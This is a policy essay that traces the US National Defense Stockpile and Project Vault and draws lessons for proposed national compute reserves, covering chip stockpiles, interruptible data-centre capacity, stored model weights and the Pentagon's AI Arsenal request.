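# Lessons from strategic materials stockpiling for proposals to build national compute reserves

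## Kinds of reserve, and what kind of good compute is

A strategic reserve is a supply of a good that a government holds, or can call on, when ordinary markets fail to deliver it. The United States has kept one for metals and other industrial materials since 1939, now called the National Defense Stockpile. Since 2021, officials, researchers and AI companies have proposed a reserve of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, in forms that range from stored chips to government data centres and rights over commercial machines. Whether the experience with metals is a useful guide to a compute reserve depends on what kind of good compute is and which kind of reserve its supporters mean.

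Governments have reasons to consider compute reserves now. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes how Washington, which used to concentrate on subsidies for chip factories, now aims to strengthen the wider "stack" of technology on which AI runs. Beijing has drafted a plan for a $295 billion national grid of AI data centres, with 80% of the chips made in China, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026). Financial exchanges want to trade compute as they trade grain and crude oil. Terry Duffy, the head of the exchange operator CME Group, calls compute "the new oil of the 21st century", and *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that others make the same comparison. Since the United States keeps an oil reserve, the comparison loosely suggests a compute reserve. But an hour of computing, unlike oil,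 can't be stored, which matters a great deal for any plan to hold compute in reserve.

### Four forms of reserve

A reserve is any arrangement that gives a government assured access to a good when normal supply fails. The government need not own the good. In the early 1980s Switzerland, for instance, gave minerals importers cheap loans and tax rebates to hold about a year's normal supply themselves. Reserves come in four forms:

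- A stockpile consists of physical goods that a government buys in advance and stores, such as the cobalt that the National Defense Stockpile held for jet engines and other wartime needs.
- A buffer stock also consists of physical goods, but its managers buy and sell in peacetime to smooth prices or cover short gaps in supply; Sweden kept a separate peacetime stock of chromium, manganese, cobalt and vanadium for interruptions short of war.
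- Standby capacity is plant that can switch to emergency production, such as an American zinc mine that closed when prices were low and could reopen if imports stopped.
- A priority right is a claim to be served before other customers, as when a law obliges a steel mill to fill a defence order ahead of its commercial ones.

These forms differ in what delays delivery after a decision to use the reserve. For a stockpile, it is mostly transport. Standby capacity needs workers, inputs and time to start up. A priority right can work within days, but it adds no supply, so someone else goes without, and it is worthless if the supplier has stopped producing. A reserve may combine several forms, and many disputes about compute reserves are about the mix.

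*Strategic and Critical Nonfuel Minerals* (1983), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report, distinguishes stockpiles by their purpose. A defence stockpile is for use only in time of war. An economic stockpile, the CBO's term for a buffer stock, smooths out shortages and sudden price rises when supply of a single mineral breaks down somewhere. The same tonne of cobalt could serve either purpose, and the CBO noted that Congress could pass new legislation allowing the defence stockpile to be used in local disruptions. The CBO counted the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's store of crude oil, as an economic stockpile because officials would presumably auction the oil in circumstances well short of war.

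The distinction between defence stocks and buffer stocks affects how to judge a reserve. If nobody touches a defence stock for thirty years, it may be doing its job, but the managers of a buffer stock with the same record have either been lucky or failed to act. American law has kept the National Defense Stockpile a defence stock. Under the rules described in the National Research Council's *Managing Materials for a Twenty-first Century Military* (2008), the President may release materials when the national defence needs them, in a declared war or a national emergency, but not for economic reasons.

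### What compute consists of

AI computation consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip that carries out thousands of these multiplications at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first designed to draw images on screens. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that Nvidia, an American company, sells more than 80% of the high-end GPUs for AI. During the shortage of 2023, the price of Nvidia's H100 GPU rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000.

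An accelerator needs fast memory beside it to hold the numbers it works on. Network links join thousands of accelerators so that they can share one job, and a data centre houses, powers and cools the machines. Operators, mostly large cloud companies and smaller firms that specialise in GPUs, schedule jobs, replace broken parts and rent out computing time. Customers buy that time either for training, which sets the numbers inside a model, or for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

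Some features of the compute industry suit a government that wants a reserve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) is about regulating AI, but the properties it identifies also matter for reserves. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter version from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), outsiders can detect compute, owners can exclude others from it, and anyone with access can count the chips and measure their use. Very few companies make the tools, the chips or the data centres. A planner can therefore draw up an inventory and knows which companies to approach, but has few alternative sellers.

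The usual unit of compute is one accelerator running for one hour. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) explains that CME Group and the data company Silicon Data settled in May 2026 on a Standardized Compute Unit, equal to one H100 working for an hour on 16-bit numbers, with fixed coefficients to convert other chips. Their proposed futures contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. CME had hoped to open trading in early October 2026, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have the regulator's approval by then.

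An hour of compute is a much less uniform unit than a tonne of refined copper. Silicon Data's research, cited in Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*, found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs varies by as much as 38% in real conditions, because memory, networking, cooling, location and software all affect it. *Agora* (2025) found that jobs run on the same hardware at the same hourly rate differed by a factor of up to 45 in their use of a particular resource. A reserve of a million GPU-hours may therefore be ample for one emergency task but unsuitable for another, much as a stock of metal in the wrong grade would be.

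Electricity enters the account separately from the chips. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026), which applies the pricing method of power grids to data centres, derives the price of one request to an AI model. Leaving out a scaling factor and some other costs, the result is

$$p \approx e\,(\nu + \mu^{P}) + a\,\mu^{G}$$

Here $e$ is the energy the request uses, including cooling, and $\nu$ is the local price of electricity. The term $\mu^{P}$ is the extra value of power when the site has reached its power limit, and is zero otherwise. On the right, $a$ is the GPU time the request uses. The term $\mu^{G}$ is the value of more GPU time when the GPUs are fully busy, and is zero otherwise. Compute can therefore run short because a site lacks either chips or power, and adding chips fixes only a shortage of chips.

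### The chip and the hour

Economists distinguish a stock, the quantity of something that exists at a moment, from a flow, the quantity that arrives over a period. Water in a reservoir is a stock, and water flowing out through a pipe is a flow. Accelerators are a stock that yields a flow of computing hours, and computing tasks use those hours.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, treats hours of computing as what buyers want. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the commodity behind a typical contract is access to capacity on rented hardware. The request also quotes Federico Bandi's estimate that the accelerators in place at the end of 2025 yield computing worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The upper figure is three times the lower one, which suggests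 how hard it still is to price this computing.

A chip can be stored, but an hour of its computing time cannot. Friedman, in *Perps Don't Work for Compute Derivatives*, compares a GPU that sits idle at two in the morning to an airline seat that flew empty, because the lost revenue can't be recovered. *Intelligence Futures*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts AI companies with power companies, which can at least stockpile coal. The CFTC's own precedent is electricity, which buyers also have to use more or less as it arrives. Chips also lose value as better ones replace them. *AI Token Futures Market* puts the interval between generations at 18 to 24 months, so a chip bought for delivery in a year may be out of date when it arrives.

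Rented GPU-hours can't be stored, so their futures prices aren't tied to present prices the way copper's are. Suppose copper costs $S$ today, and storing it for a year, with interest, costs $c$. If the price $F$ for delivery in a year rises above $S + c$, a trader can buy copper now, store it, promise it for next year at $F$ and keep the difference. Traders repeat this trade, called cash-and-carry, until $F \leq S + c$ again. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* summarises a working paper which concludes that compute futures reflect expected rental prices plus a premium for risk.

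A government stockpile works like a cash-and-carry trade on the public's behalf. Officials buy metal in a quiet year, pay a carrying cost $c$ every year after that, and have the metal in an emergency. Hours of computing can't be stored this way, so any compute reserve has to hold chips, buildings and power connections, contracts, the results of earlier computing, or some combination of these.

### Three hard cases

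A warehouse of 10,000 new accelerators in their boxes, with no power supply, is an ordinary stockpile of chips by the definition above. Whether it is also a reserve of compute depends on the data centres that would use the chips. If they have empty racks and spare electricity because chip deliveries have stopped, the stored chips are valuable, since they could fill the racks or replace failed units. If the data centres have reached their power limits, $\mu^{G}$ in the equation above is zero, and one more chip adds nothing unless it does more work per watt than the chip it replaces.

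Metals raise the same difficulty. The CBO judged that refining furnace capacity for manganese and platinum was as important to security as the supply of ore, and in 1982 the government began having its chromite and manganese ores upgraded into ferroalloys, partly to keep American furnaces in business. Accelerators without a powered building are much like ore without a furnace. Unlike stored ore, however, each stored accelerator forgoes 8,760 hours of computing a year, or nearly 88 million hours for 10,000 accelerators.

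A government data centre that is fully busy in peacetime can still serve as a reserve if the government has the power to interrupt its work. Metal is available in a war because nobody used it before, whereas leaving computers idle wastes them. Commercial clouds already sell interruptible time. A customer on cheaper "spot" terms accepts that the operator may take the machine back, while a customer who pays for reserved capacity keeps it.

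The size of such a reserve is the computing capacity used for work that can wait. If a centre has 10,000 accelerators and 6,000 of them run weather forecasts or other work that cannot stop, the government can claim the remaining 4,000 in an emergency, or about 2.9 million GPU-hours a month. The reserve is zero if everything the centre does is essential. It is also zero if no rule allows existing users to be displaced, in which case the centre is a public service comparable to a national laboratory. A busy data centre used as a reserve therefore combines standby capacity with a priority right over the government's own machines. Interrupted users lose time, and they need to have saved their work at a point from which they can resume.

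A government could instead buy computing in advance and store the results. The obvious candidate is a trained model, whose weights (the numbers set during training) fit on ordinary storage drives. This is a real stock, and in some ways a better one than metal, because using the weights does not use them up and copying them costs almost nothing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. That is convenient for a reserve but also dangerous, because a rival who obtains a copy has the whole stock, even though the owner still has it too.

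A government that stores a model's weights does not have to repeat the training, but it still needs accelerators to run the model, so even excellent weights are of little use to a country without a working data centre. Other results need little or no further computing, such as a list of flaws in a power grid's software or the design of a drug. These can be stockpiled much as materials are, but planners must likewise guess beforehand what an emergency will require. To answer a question they did not foresee, such as the structure of a new virus, the government still needs accelerators, electricity and the right to use both.

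## The US National Defense Stockpile from 1939 to 2026

The purpose, size and managing agency of the National Defense Stockpile have changed several times since 1939. The values below are in the dollars of the year named. They come from the National Research Council's history, except those for 2023, which come from figures that Keys (2023) compiled for the Congressional Research Service in *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials*. Officials valued the stock in different ways over time. For example, the 1941 figure is the value of what buyers had acquired, while the 1964 figure is a market value.

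| Date | Inventory (current dollars) | Who set policy | Emergency the stock was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | $54 million | War, Navy and Interior Departments | A war that cuts off imports |
| December 1952 | $4.0 billion | Munitions Board | A five-year conventional war, with essential civilian needs |
| 1956 | $4.7 billion | Office of Defense Mobilization | A year's normal use, with imports from Canada and Mexico only |
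| September 1964 | $8.2 billion (three stocks) | Office of Emergency Planning | A three-year war |
| 1989 | $9.6 billion | Defense Department | A global conventional war of at least three years |
| April 1992 | $7.1 billion | Defense Department | Regional conflicts |
| May 2007 | $1.1 billion | Defense Department | Short conflicts, with most foreign suppliers still open |
| March 2023 | $0.9 billion | Defense Department | A year of war with China and an attack on the United States, then three years of recovery |

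Inflation distorts the comparison considerably. At the rates Keys uses to convert old appropriations into 2024 dollars, the 1941 figure of $54 million becomes about $0.9 billion, and the 1952 figure of $4.0 billion becomes about $61 billion. In real terms, the 2023 stockpile was therefore roughly as large as the one the country had when it entered the Second World War.

### A small stock and a large war

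The idea of a national stockpile came out of the First World War, when American industry ran short of imported minerals. In 1922 the War Department set up the Army and Navy Munitions Board to plan for the next mobilisation, and the board eventually listed 42 materials that wartime factories would need. The Strategic Materials Act of June 1939 authorised the War and Navy Departments, acting with the Interior Department, to spend $100 million on a stockpile, but Congress appropriated only $70 million. The government had obtained small quantities of chromite, manganese, rubber and tin by May 1940, and $54 million worth of materials by the time of Pearl Harbor.

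During the war, the government relied mainly on the Metals Reserve Company, a subsidiary of its Reconstruction Finance Corporation, to buy metals and minerals for immediate use. According to Keys, the company spent $2.75 billion (about $42.9 billion in 2024 dollars) on 50 materials from 51 countries, 39 American states and the Philippines. That was about fifty times the value of the materials the stockpile had acquired. The company also paid American producers $350 million in subsidies to open new sources and raise output. Officials treated the stockpile as a last resort, and the President released only six materials from it between 1942 and 1944.

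In their first report to Congress, the War and Navy Departments argued that an adequately funded stockpile law in the early 1930s would have made most of this expensive wartime buying unnecessary. The claim cannot be tested, and the departments were asking for a bigger stockpile when they made it. The dates do support a weaker version. In the thirty months between the Act and the American entry into the war, Congress did not appropriate all the money it had authorised.

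The same record also supports the view that stockpiles are less necessary for a rich government with access to many sellers, because it can buy most of what it needs during the emergency. This worked for metals because the Metals Reserve Company could buy from 51 countries. A government that urgently needed accelerators would have only a handful of chipmakers to buy from, so the argument for buying in advance is probably stronger for chips than it was for most metals, at least on this point.

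### The Cold War stock

The debate over a permanent stockpile began before the war ended. Some participants wanted a purely military stock, while others wanted it to serve civilian industry and foreign trade as well. They also disagreed over whether buyers should have to favour American producers. The Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act of 1946 was a compromise. It kept the preference for American goods, let the War, Navy and Interior secretaries choose the materials in cooperation with four other departments, and moved leftover wartime stocks into the stockpile free of charge. Only the President could release materials for use, and officials generally needed congressional approval to sell materials that had not become obsolete.

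By 1950 the stockpile was worth $1.6 billion at market prices, with another $500 million on order, out of a planned $4.0 billion. Military planners had also come to see it as a deterrent. Their 1949 report to Congress proposed telling the world when the stockpile was complete, because this knowledge would be "a significant factor in preventing future war".

Then North Korea invaded the South, and Congress appropriated $2.9 billion for the stockpile within six months. Most of the taxpayer money the stockpile has ever received arrived around that time. In Keys's table of appropriations, fiscal years 1950 and 1951 account for about 73% of the money Congress provided between 1939 and 1969, which came to $6.0 billion in nominal dollars ($94 billion in 2024 dollars). Former President Eisenhower complained in 1963 that the country had repeated its mistake, and that "realistic stockpiling" began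 only after Americans were fighting in Korea.

The government used little of the stockpile during the Korean War. Between December 1949 and December 1952 the stockpile's value rose from $1.15 billion to $4.02 billion, while the government released only about $60 million worth of materials, mainly aluminium and copper. Officials also diverted to industry large quantities that were on order for the stockpile, and the Munitions Board thought these diversions excessive. The government was buying for a future five-year war while factories were short of metal for the current one, which made sense only if Korea looked like the start of a larger war, as it did to many people in Washington.

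During the 1950s, materials entered the stock for reasons that had less to do with war. A 1954 law let the Agriculture Department barter surplus American food for foreign commodities, which went into a supplemental stockpile. The government built up another stock by subsidising new mines and smelters under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it direct and finance industry for defence. By September 1964, the original stockpile held $6.0 billion worth of materials, the supplemental one $1.3 billion and the Defense Production Act stock nearly $0.9 billion. Congress merged the three in 1965.

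In 1958 planners cut the assumed length of a war from five years to three, which reduced the amount the stockpile needed to hold. In 1962 President Kennedy said he was astonished at how much the stockpile exceeded wartime needs. Sales reached $2.05 billion by mid-1974. Some of the metal went to relieve peacetime shortages, such as those of copper, lead and zinc in 1964, so for a few years the stockpile worked partly as a buffer stock. Two official bodies later proposed making that role formal. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggested that Congress consider releases for short-term economic emergencies, and in 1976 a national commission on shortages endorsed a separate economic stockpile.

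Congress did not take up either idea. The Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Revision Act of 1979 required planners to prepare for a global conventional war lasting at least three years, with total mobilisation of the economy. Since 1946 the proceeds of stockpile sales had gone to the Treasury's general receipts, but the Act put them in a National Defense Stockpile Transaction Fund, which could pay for new purchases and running costs. Congress had tried a similar revolving fund in 1941 and dropped it in 1946. Net receipts to the Transaction Fund reached nearly $1.2 billion by September 1988.

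A revolving fund works well for a stockpile with a large surplus of goods that hold their price. In the 1980s, managers could sell materials they no longer needed and use the proceeds to buy those they lacked. Their main difficulty was a legal ceiling of $250 million on the fund, which forced them to suspend sales in 1985. The income ends once the surplus is sold. A reserve of accelerators could not rely on such a fund for long, because the chips managers no longer wanted would mostly be old and would have lost much of their value.

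The same Act made the newly created Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for stockpile policy and left the General Services Administration, the government's property manager, in charge of the warehouses, purchases and sales. In the mid-1980s a study for President Reagan's National Security Council concluded that most of the stock was unnecessary, but many in Congress disagreed. In December 1987 Congress required the President to put a single office in charge of both policy and operations, and in February 1988 Reagan made the Secretary of Defense the National Defense Stockpile Manager.

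The stockpile's value peaked the next year at $9.6 billion, when it held 91 items in 62 classes of material. About $1.5 billion of the total exceeded the official goals, but meeting the goals for other materials would have cost another $12.5 billion.

### Selling it off

The end of the Cold War removed the emergency the stockpile was meant for. Officials now planned for regional wars and regarded many more foreign suppliers as reliable. They also reportedly assumed seven to nine years' warning of any new great-power threat, which would leave time to buy everything back. In April 1992 the Defense Department told Congress that it needed $3.3 billion worth of materials and held $7.1 billion worth. The department stopped buying, and in the defence act for fiscal 1993 Congress authorised the sale of large quantities of 44 materials.

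The same act restricted the stockpile to national defence and barred its use for economic or budgetary purposes. The sales that followed still raised considerable money for the budget, since Congress directed most of the proceeds to uses outside the stockpile. Sales totalled $6.1 billion from fiscal 1992 to fiscal 2006. By May 2007 the stockpile held 28 materials worth about $1.1 billion, and its managers expected to sell all the remaining excess by 2020.

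Whether the decision was sound depends mostly on the assumption about warning. Selling surplus tin and zinc made sense if officials would have had seven to nine years to see a threat coming and would have acted on it, because the metals cost money to store and the market could supply more. The experience of 1939 to 1941 gives reason to doubt that they would have acted. It also isn't clear that suppliers would still have been available. The National Research Council noted that the stockpile had not bought or upgraded any materials since 1997, and in those years China came to dominate the processing of many of the minerals concerned.

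In March 2023 the inventory was worth $912.3 million, and total assets, including cash and other items, were $1.3 billion. Keys calculated that the inventory covered about 6% of the shortfalls the Defense Department expected in its main war scenario. The usable value may have been lower, because the department had reported that mercury made up a large part of the stock's market value in 2021, and US law forbids the stockpile to sell its mercury.

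### Who runs the stockpile, and how Congress approves its plans

The Secretary of Defense is still the Stockpile Manager, but delegates the work through an under secretary to the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), the military's supply organisation. A small branch, DLA Strategic Materials, buys, stores and sells the materials. It reported 72 civilian employees in fiscal 2022. The stockpile is held at six sites in Indiana, Ohio, West Virginia, New York and Arizona, compared with 318 locations in August 1953.

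DLA must look first to American sources, then to companies in the wider defence industrial base, which by law includes Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and only then to other foreign suppliers. A 2013 law also requires it to recover materials from scrap that other agencies make available. In 2022 it turned old night-vision lenses and the turret windows of armoured vehicles into 3,000 kilograms of very pure germanium, about a tenth of annual American demand.

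The Annual Materials Plan lists the maximum quantity of each material that DLA may buy, sell or upgrade in the coming fiscal year. Under the procedure that the National Research Council described in 2008, the Market Impact Committee first reviews the plan. The Commerce and State Departments co-chair this committee, which includes officials from several departments and consults the industries that produce and use the materials. The plan then goes to Congress by 15 February, and the armed services committees of both houses must approve it before it takes effect on the first day of the fiscal year. Selling surplus material also requires specific legislation. Congress must receive 45 days' notice before the President changes the quantity the stockpile should hold.

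In December 2022 Congress created a board of directors for the stockpile, with at least 13 members. An assistant secretary of defense chairs the board and picks four experts. The Commerce, State, Energy and Interior Departments choose four members, and senior members of the armed services committees choose the other four. The board approves the yearly budget plan and weighs the market effects of purchases and sales, a task the law had given to the Market Impact Committee. That committee was still asking industry for comments in 2023, and Keys could not yet say how the two bodies would divide the work.

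This procedure gives Congress a check but slows purchases. The committee asked for comments on the fiscal 2025 plan in September 2023, almost 13 months before that year began. Such a delay hardly matters for ferrochromium, but an agency that chose accelerators on the same schedule would commit to a model that might be halfway to being replaced before the first purchase.

### The revival since 2022

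The defence act for fiscal 2021 set a goal of ending dependence on vulnerable foreign sources of critical materials for defence by January 2035. Congress then appropriated $125 million for the stockpile in fiscal 2022 and $93.5 million in fiscal 2023, the first substantial sums in decades. It had authorised $1 billion for 2023, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress appropriated less than a tenth of that amount. Keys put the gap between the stockpile's assets and the planners' estimate of what it needed at $13.5 billion. At the average rate of those two years, closing the gap would have taken more than 120 years.

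The defence act for fiscal 2024 allowed DLA to sign multi-year contracts for minerals processed in the United States, which matters because a company is unlikely to build a refinery for one year's order. The larger change came in 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act provided $2 billion for the stockpile. A House committee had first proposed $2.5 billion, according to Northey (2025), *House reconciliation bill includes billions for minerals*. The Transaction Fund previously had a little over $958 million in assets, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Federal push for critical minerals stockpiling* (2026), so the act roughly tripled its resources.

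DLA moved quickly to spend the money. In August 2025 it was managing about 50 materials (Bohan, 2025, *DLA R&D’s expanded strategic materials program helps reduce critical materials risks*). That year the Defense Department announced plans to buy up to $1 billion worth. Verdict lists $245 million of antimony from the US Antimony Corporation, $100 million of tantalum and a combined $45 million of scandium from Rio Tinto and APL Engineered Materials. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked for offers of up to $300 million of lithium (Northey, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $300M worth of lithium to stockpile*).

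Announced totals are often ceilings. The largest recent contract, for tungsten, is with a unit of the Elmet Group and is worth up to about $2 billion. The Yeshiva World's *$2 BILLION BOOST*, citing Reuters, puts the guaranteed part at $150 million, or 7.5%. The rest depends on later orders. Lin (2026) notes in *On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War* that nobody has mined tungsten commercially in the United States since 2015, when cheap imports undercut the last producers. The contract is therefore partly an attempt to create a domestic supply for the stockpile, and the inventory will probably grow much more slowly than the announcements suggest.

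Tungsten is also a priority for a broader Pentagon programme, FORTRESS America, which formally began on 30 September 2026. The plan is to hold enough minerals, fuel and munitions on American soil to continue a major war even if sabotage or cyberattacks knocked out domestic factories and power grids. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, whom Lin interviewed, compares its planned scale with that of the Cold War. Cold War planners, however, kept at least as much war matériel overseas, near the expected battlefields, as at home, whereas FORTRESS is meant to prepare for possible attacks on American industry itself. According to Lin, American demand for the most common type of rare-earth magnet was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025, and domestic sources supplied only 300.

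### Project Vault

The law bars using the defence stockpile for economic problems, such as the shortage that would follow if China stopped selling rare earths to American carmakers in peacetime. Ford had to idle a Chicago assembly plant for a week in May 2025 when rare earths ran short. Project Vault, which President Trump announced on 2 February 2026, is meant to cover such shortages with a separate reserve that Axios' *What to watch in new Trump $12 billion critical-minerals plan* (2026) describes as being for commercial use.

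Its money comes mainly from the Export-Import Bank (Ex-Im), a federal agency that usually finances American exports. EXIM (2026) announced a direct loan of up to $10 billion, the largest in the bank's history. Private investors are to add about $2 billion, or $1.67 billion according to Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*, citing Bloomberg. With either figure, the planned reserve is larger in current dollars than the National Defense Stockpile was at its peak in 1989, though this compares a credit line with materials actually held.

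Manufacturers subscribe to Project Vault by requesting particular minerals, in the quantity and grade they use, and paying an upfront fee. The commodity traders Hartree, Mercuria and Traxys buy the material, and a company called VaultCo stores it in the United States. The manufacturers then withdraw set amounts each year, according to *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders But They Want More Details* (Fortnam, 2026). Boeing, GE Vernova, Western Digital and the battery maker Clarios were among the first to express interest.

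John Jovanovic, who chairs Ex-Im, argues that manufacturers hold too little inventory because nobody rewards them for holding more. He told Reuters that Project Vault "was designed not to be a stockpile alone" (*US Project Vault aims to close first funding tranche soon, official says*, Kitco, 2026). It is also meant to give mineral producers a large, creditworthy customer.

Vault is controlled differently from the defence stock in almost every respect. VaultCo is a private company. Northey (2026) reported in *Trump's mineral stockpile takes shape* that Ex-Im has a non-voting observer on its board, and that the reserve has no Annual Materials Plan and no direct oversight by Congress. Vault's customers choose its materials, so the stock will follow the needs of companies willing to pay, whereas military planners choose what the defence stock should hold. A firm that makes something vital in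 a war but can't afford Vault's fee may have no materials stored there.

Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen objects that the loan lets a group of traders collude in buying, selling and storing minerals with public backing, and wants the bank to have a vote. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the loan's terms will give the bank enough information, and that the companies paying for the stock will watch the traders' profits themselves. She may well be right about the profits. But a lender mainly wants to know whether it will be repaid, and repayment doesn't show whether the country would have the right minerals in an emergency.

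Project Vault took most of 2026 to organise. In July the administration chose Brett Lambert, a former Pentagon industrial policy official, as executive chair (Stevenson, 2026, *Trump taps former Pentagon official to lead critical minerals stockpile*). In September Mercuria and Glencore, a mining and trading group, committed $1 billion to find and store minerals. Baskaran (2026), in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, called the result the country's first commercial strategic minerals reserve.

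Lambert said in October that a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers would receive loans totalling hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps $1 billion, to buy materials. VaultCo was talking to more than 70 companies but did not yet plan to name the chosen manufacturers, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步* (2026). MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that defence contractors have warned that the new reserve could compete with them for scarce materials and push up prices.

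Vault is in some ways a closer precedent for compute than the defence stock. It shows that Washington is prepared to finance a reserve that private companies run and whose contents commercial users choose, an arrangement that would also suit accelerators in commercial data centres. But it is a much less settled institution. The National Defense Stockpile has operated since 1939 under one statute, which Congress has repeatedly amended. Ex-Im's charter expires on 31 December 2026, and *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported at the start of the month that Congress had yet to decide whether to extend it. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Kevin Cramer would renew it for ten years.

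## Proposals for national compute reserves, and the argument behind them

So far, American compute reserves exist only as proposals from think tanks, the Pentagon and OpenAI, and as some large budget requests. None has got as far as Project Vault, which at least has a lender, an executive chair and a list of interested manufacturers. Some supporters want the government to store chips, while others want it to control working data centres. Programmes that give researchers cheap computing time often come up in the same discussions, although they serve a different purpose.

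### Chips in storage

During the pandemic, car factories stopped because they lacked microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips that control parts such as windows and brakes. In 2022, Nadaner and Gray's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* proposed adding semiconductors to federal reserves, citing the stability that the Strategic Petroleum Reserve provides. They admitted that the government's other reserves had a mixed record. The stock of protective equipment that the government created after the September 2001 attacks was nearly empty when Covid-19 arrived.

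The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, which closes a 2023 report on chips and Taiwan, rejects a general chip stockpile because American industries use too many different chips to store them like oil. A refinery can usually adjust to another grade of crude, but a chip with the wrong number of pins doesn't fit the circuit board. The paper suggests further study of a limited "smart" stockpile, perhaps run jointly with companies, but does not say which chips it would hold.

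They had firmer views on getting chip users to hold larger stocks. The Pentagon would buy several years' supply of the chips its main weapons need, or enough for a weapon's whole service life. Companies would get a 25% tax credit on chip inventories above 45 days' supply. A carmaker that uses $1 million worth of chips a day and keeps 90 days' worth would earn the credit on $45 million, or $11.25 million.

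Neither measure suits accelerators well. Buying a lifetime's supply makes sense for a missile because its electronics may stay the same for decades, but data centre owners expect to replace their accelerators every few years. And a company that is short of computing time would rather use a spare accelerator than store it to claim a tax credit.

*An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group* (Newkirk 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes to solve the problem of variety by making "foundational" chips more alike. These are the simple parts that supply power, switch voltages and read sensors. They use older manufacturing processes, and a few firms concentrated in China dominate production. Many of these chips differ in ways that don't affect how well the finished product works. But once a company has designed a circuit board for an 8-pin microcontroller,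 it can't substitute a 12-pin one, so in a shortage it may have only one possible supplier.

Under Newkirk's plan, companies in fields such as computing, cars and telecommunications would first form a buyers' group. They would identify the simple chips they all need, agree on standard designs, and promise to use them in a growing share of future products. Congress would then authorise the Commerce Department to buy the standard chips for a strategic microelectronics reserve. The department would make what economists call an advance market commitment, promising steady yearly purchases for about five years or more so that manufacturers could justify building a factory before they had many other customers.

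In a crisis the reserve would supply important government and civilian operations. Newkirk also suggests using it when supply fluctuates, as with the petroleum reserve. This would make it partly a buffer stock, unlike the National Defense Stockpile.

Newkirk acknowledges several risks. Companies may regard the features they are asked to give up as a competitive advantage, or the needs of carmakers and computer makers may overlap too little for a common standard. In that case, Newkirk proposes that the government develop production lines that can switch between many kinds of chip, a form of standby capacity. The buyers' group might also overlook a vulnerable chip, because companies know little about their suppliers' suppliers. Subsidised Chinese producers might undercut any new factory, and a fixed standard might hold back better designs unless the group revised it regularly.

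The plan depends on customers being willing to give up certain features, but buyers of accelerators are paying for those features. A standard accelerator that every AI company could accept would probably be slower than the one each company wanted. Newkirk classes Nvidia's H100 among the chips that give their users special capabilities, and hopes that a secure supply of simple parts would let users concentrate their own stockpiling on those chips. The reserve might later add high-capacity memory and field-programmable processors, whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. A stock of simple chips would still be of some use to AI, because a data centre needs power components and memory controllers as well as accelerators.

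### Machines under government control

A 2021 White House blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve relied on agreements with the owners of existing computers. On 6 November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure themselves. He was writing mainly to deny that OpenAI wanted federal guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* quotes him as writing that "building a strategic national reserve of computing power makes a lot of sense". He added that the government, not private companies, should benefit from it. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports that one reason he gave for governments to act was that large projects take years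 to build.

Altman's post contains a second version of the idea. According to CiOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), he could imagine governments deciding to "offtake a lot of computing power", or contract to buy it in advance, and then choosing how to use it. The two versions divide the risks differently. A government that owns a data centre bears the loss as the chips age, but keeps the machines if a supplier goes bankrupt. If it buys the output instead, the operator bears that loss and will charge for the risk, and the government may not get the capacity it contracted for if the operator fails. Altman listed the sale of computing capacity among OpenAI's future sources of revenue, so the company could sell to such a reserve.

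The Pentagon also wants to own more of its computing. Its fiscal 2027 budget request included $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, secure enough for highly classified work, and a first fleet of accelerators and supercomputers to fill them. Officials want this to replace the scattered GPU clusters they have funded until now. The request is about thirty times the value of the National Defense Stockpile inventory in March 2023. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a budget line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which the government would own and control outright.

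Military planners want these machines for everyday work such as logistics and threat detection, so the machines would be a reserve only to the extent that the military could set some of that work aside in an emergency.

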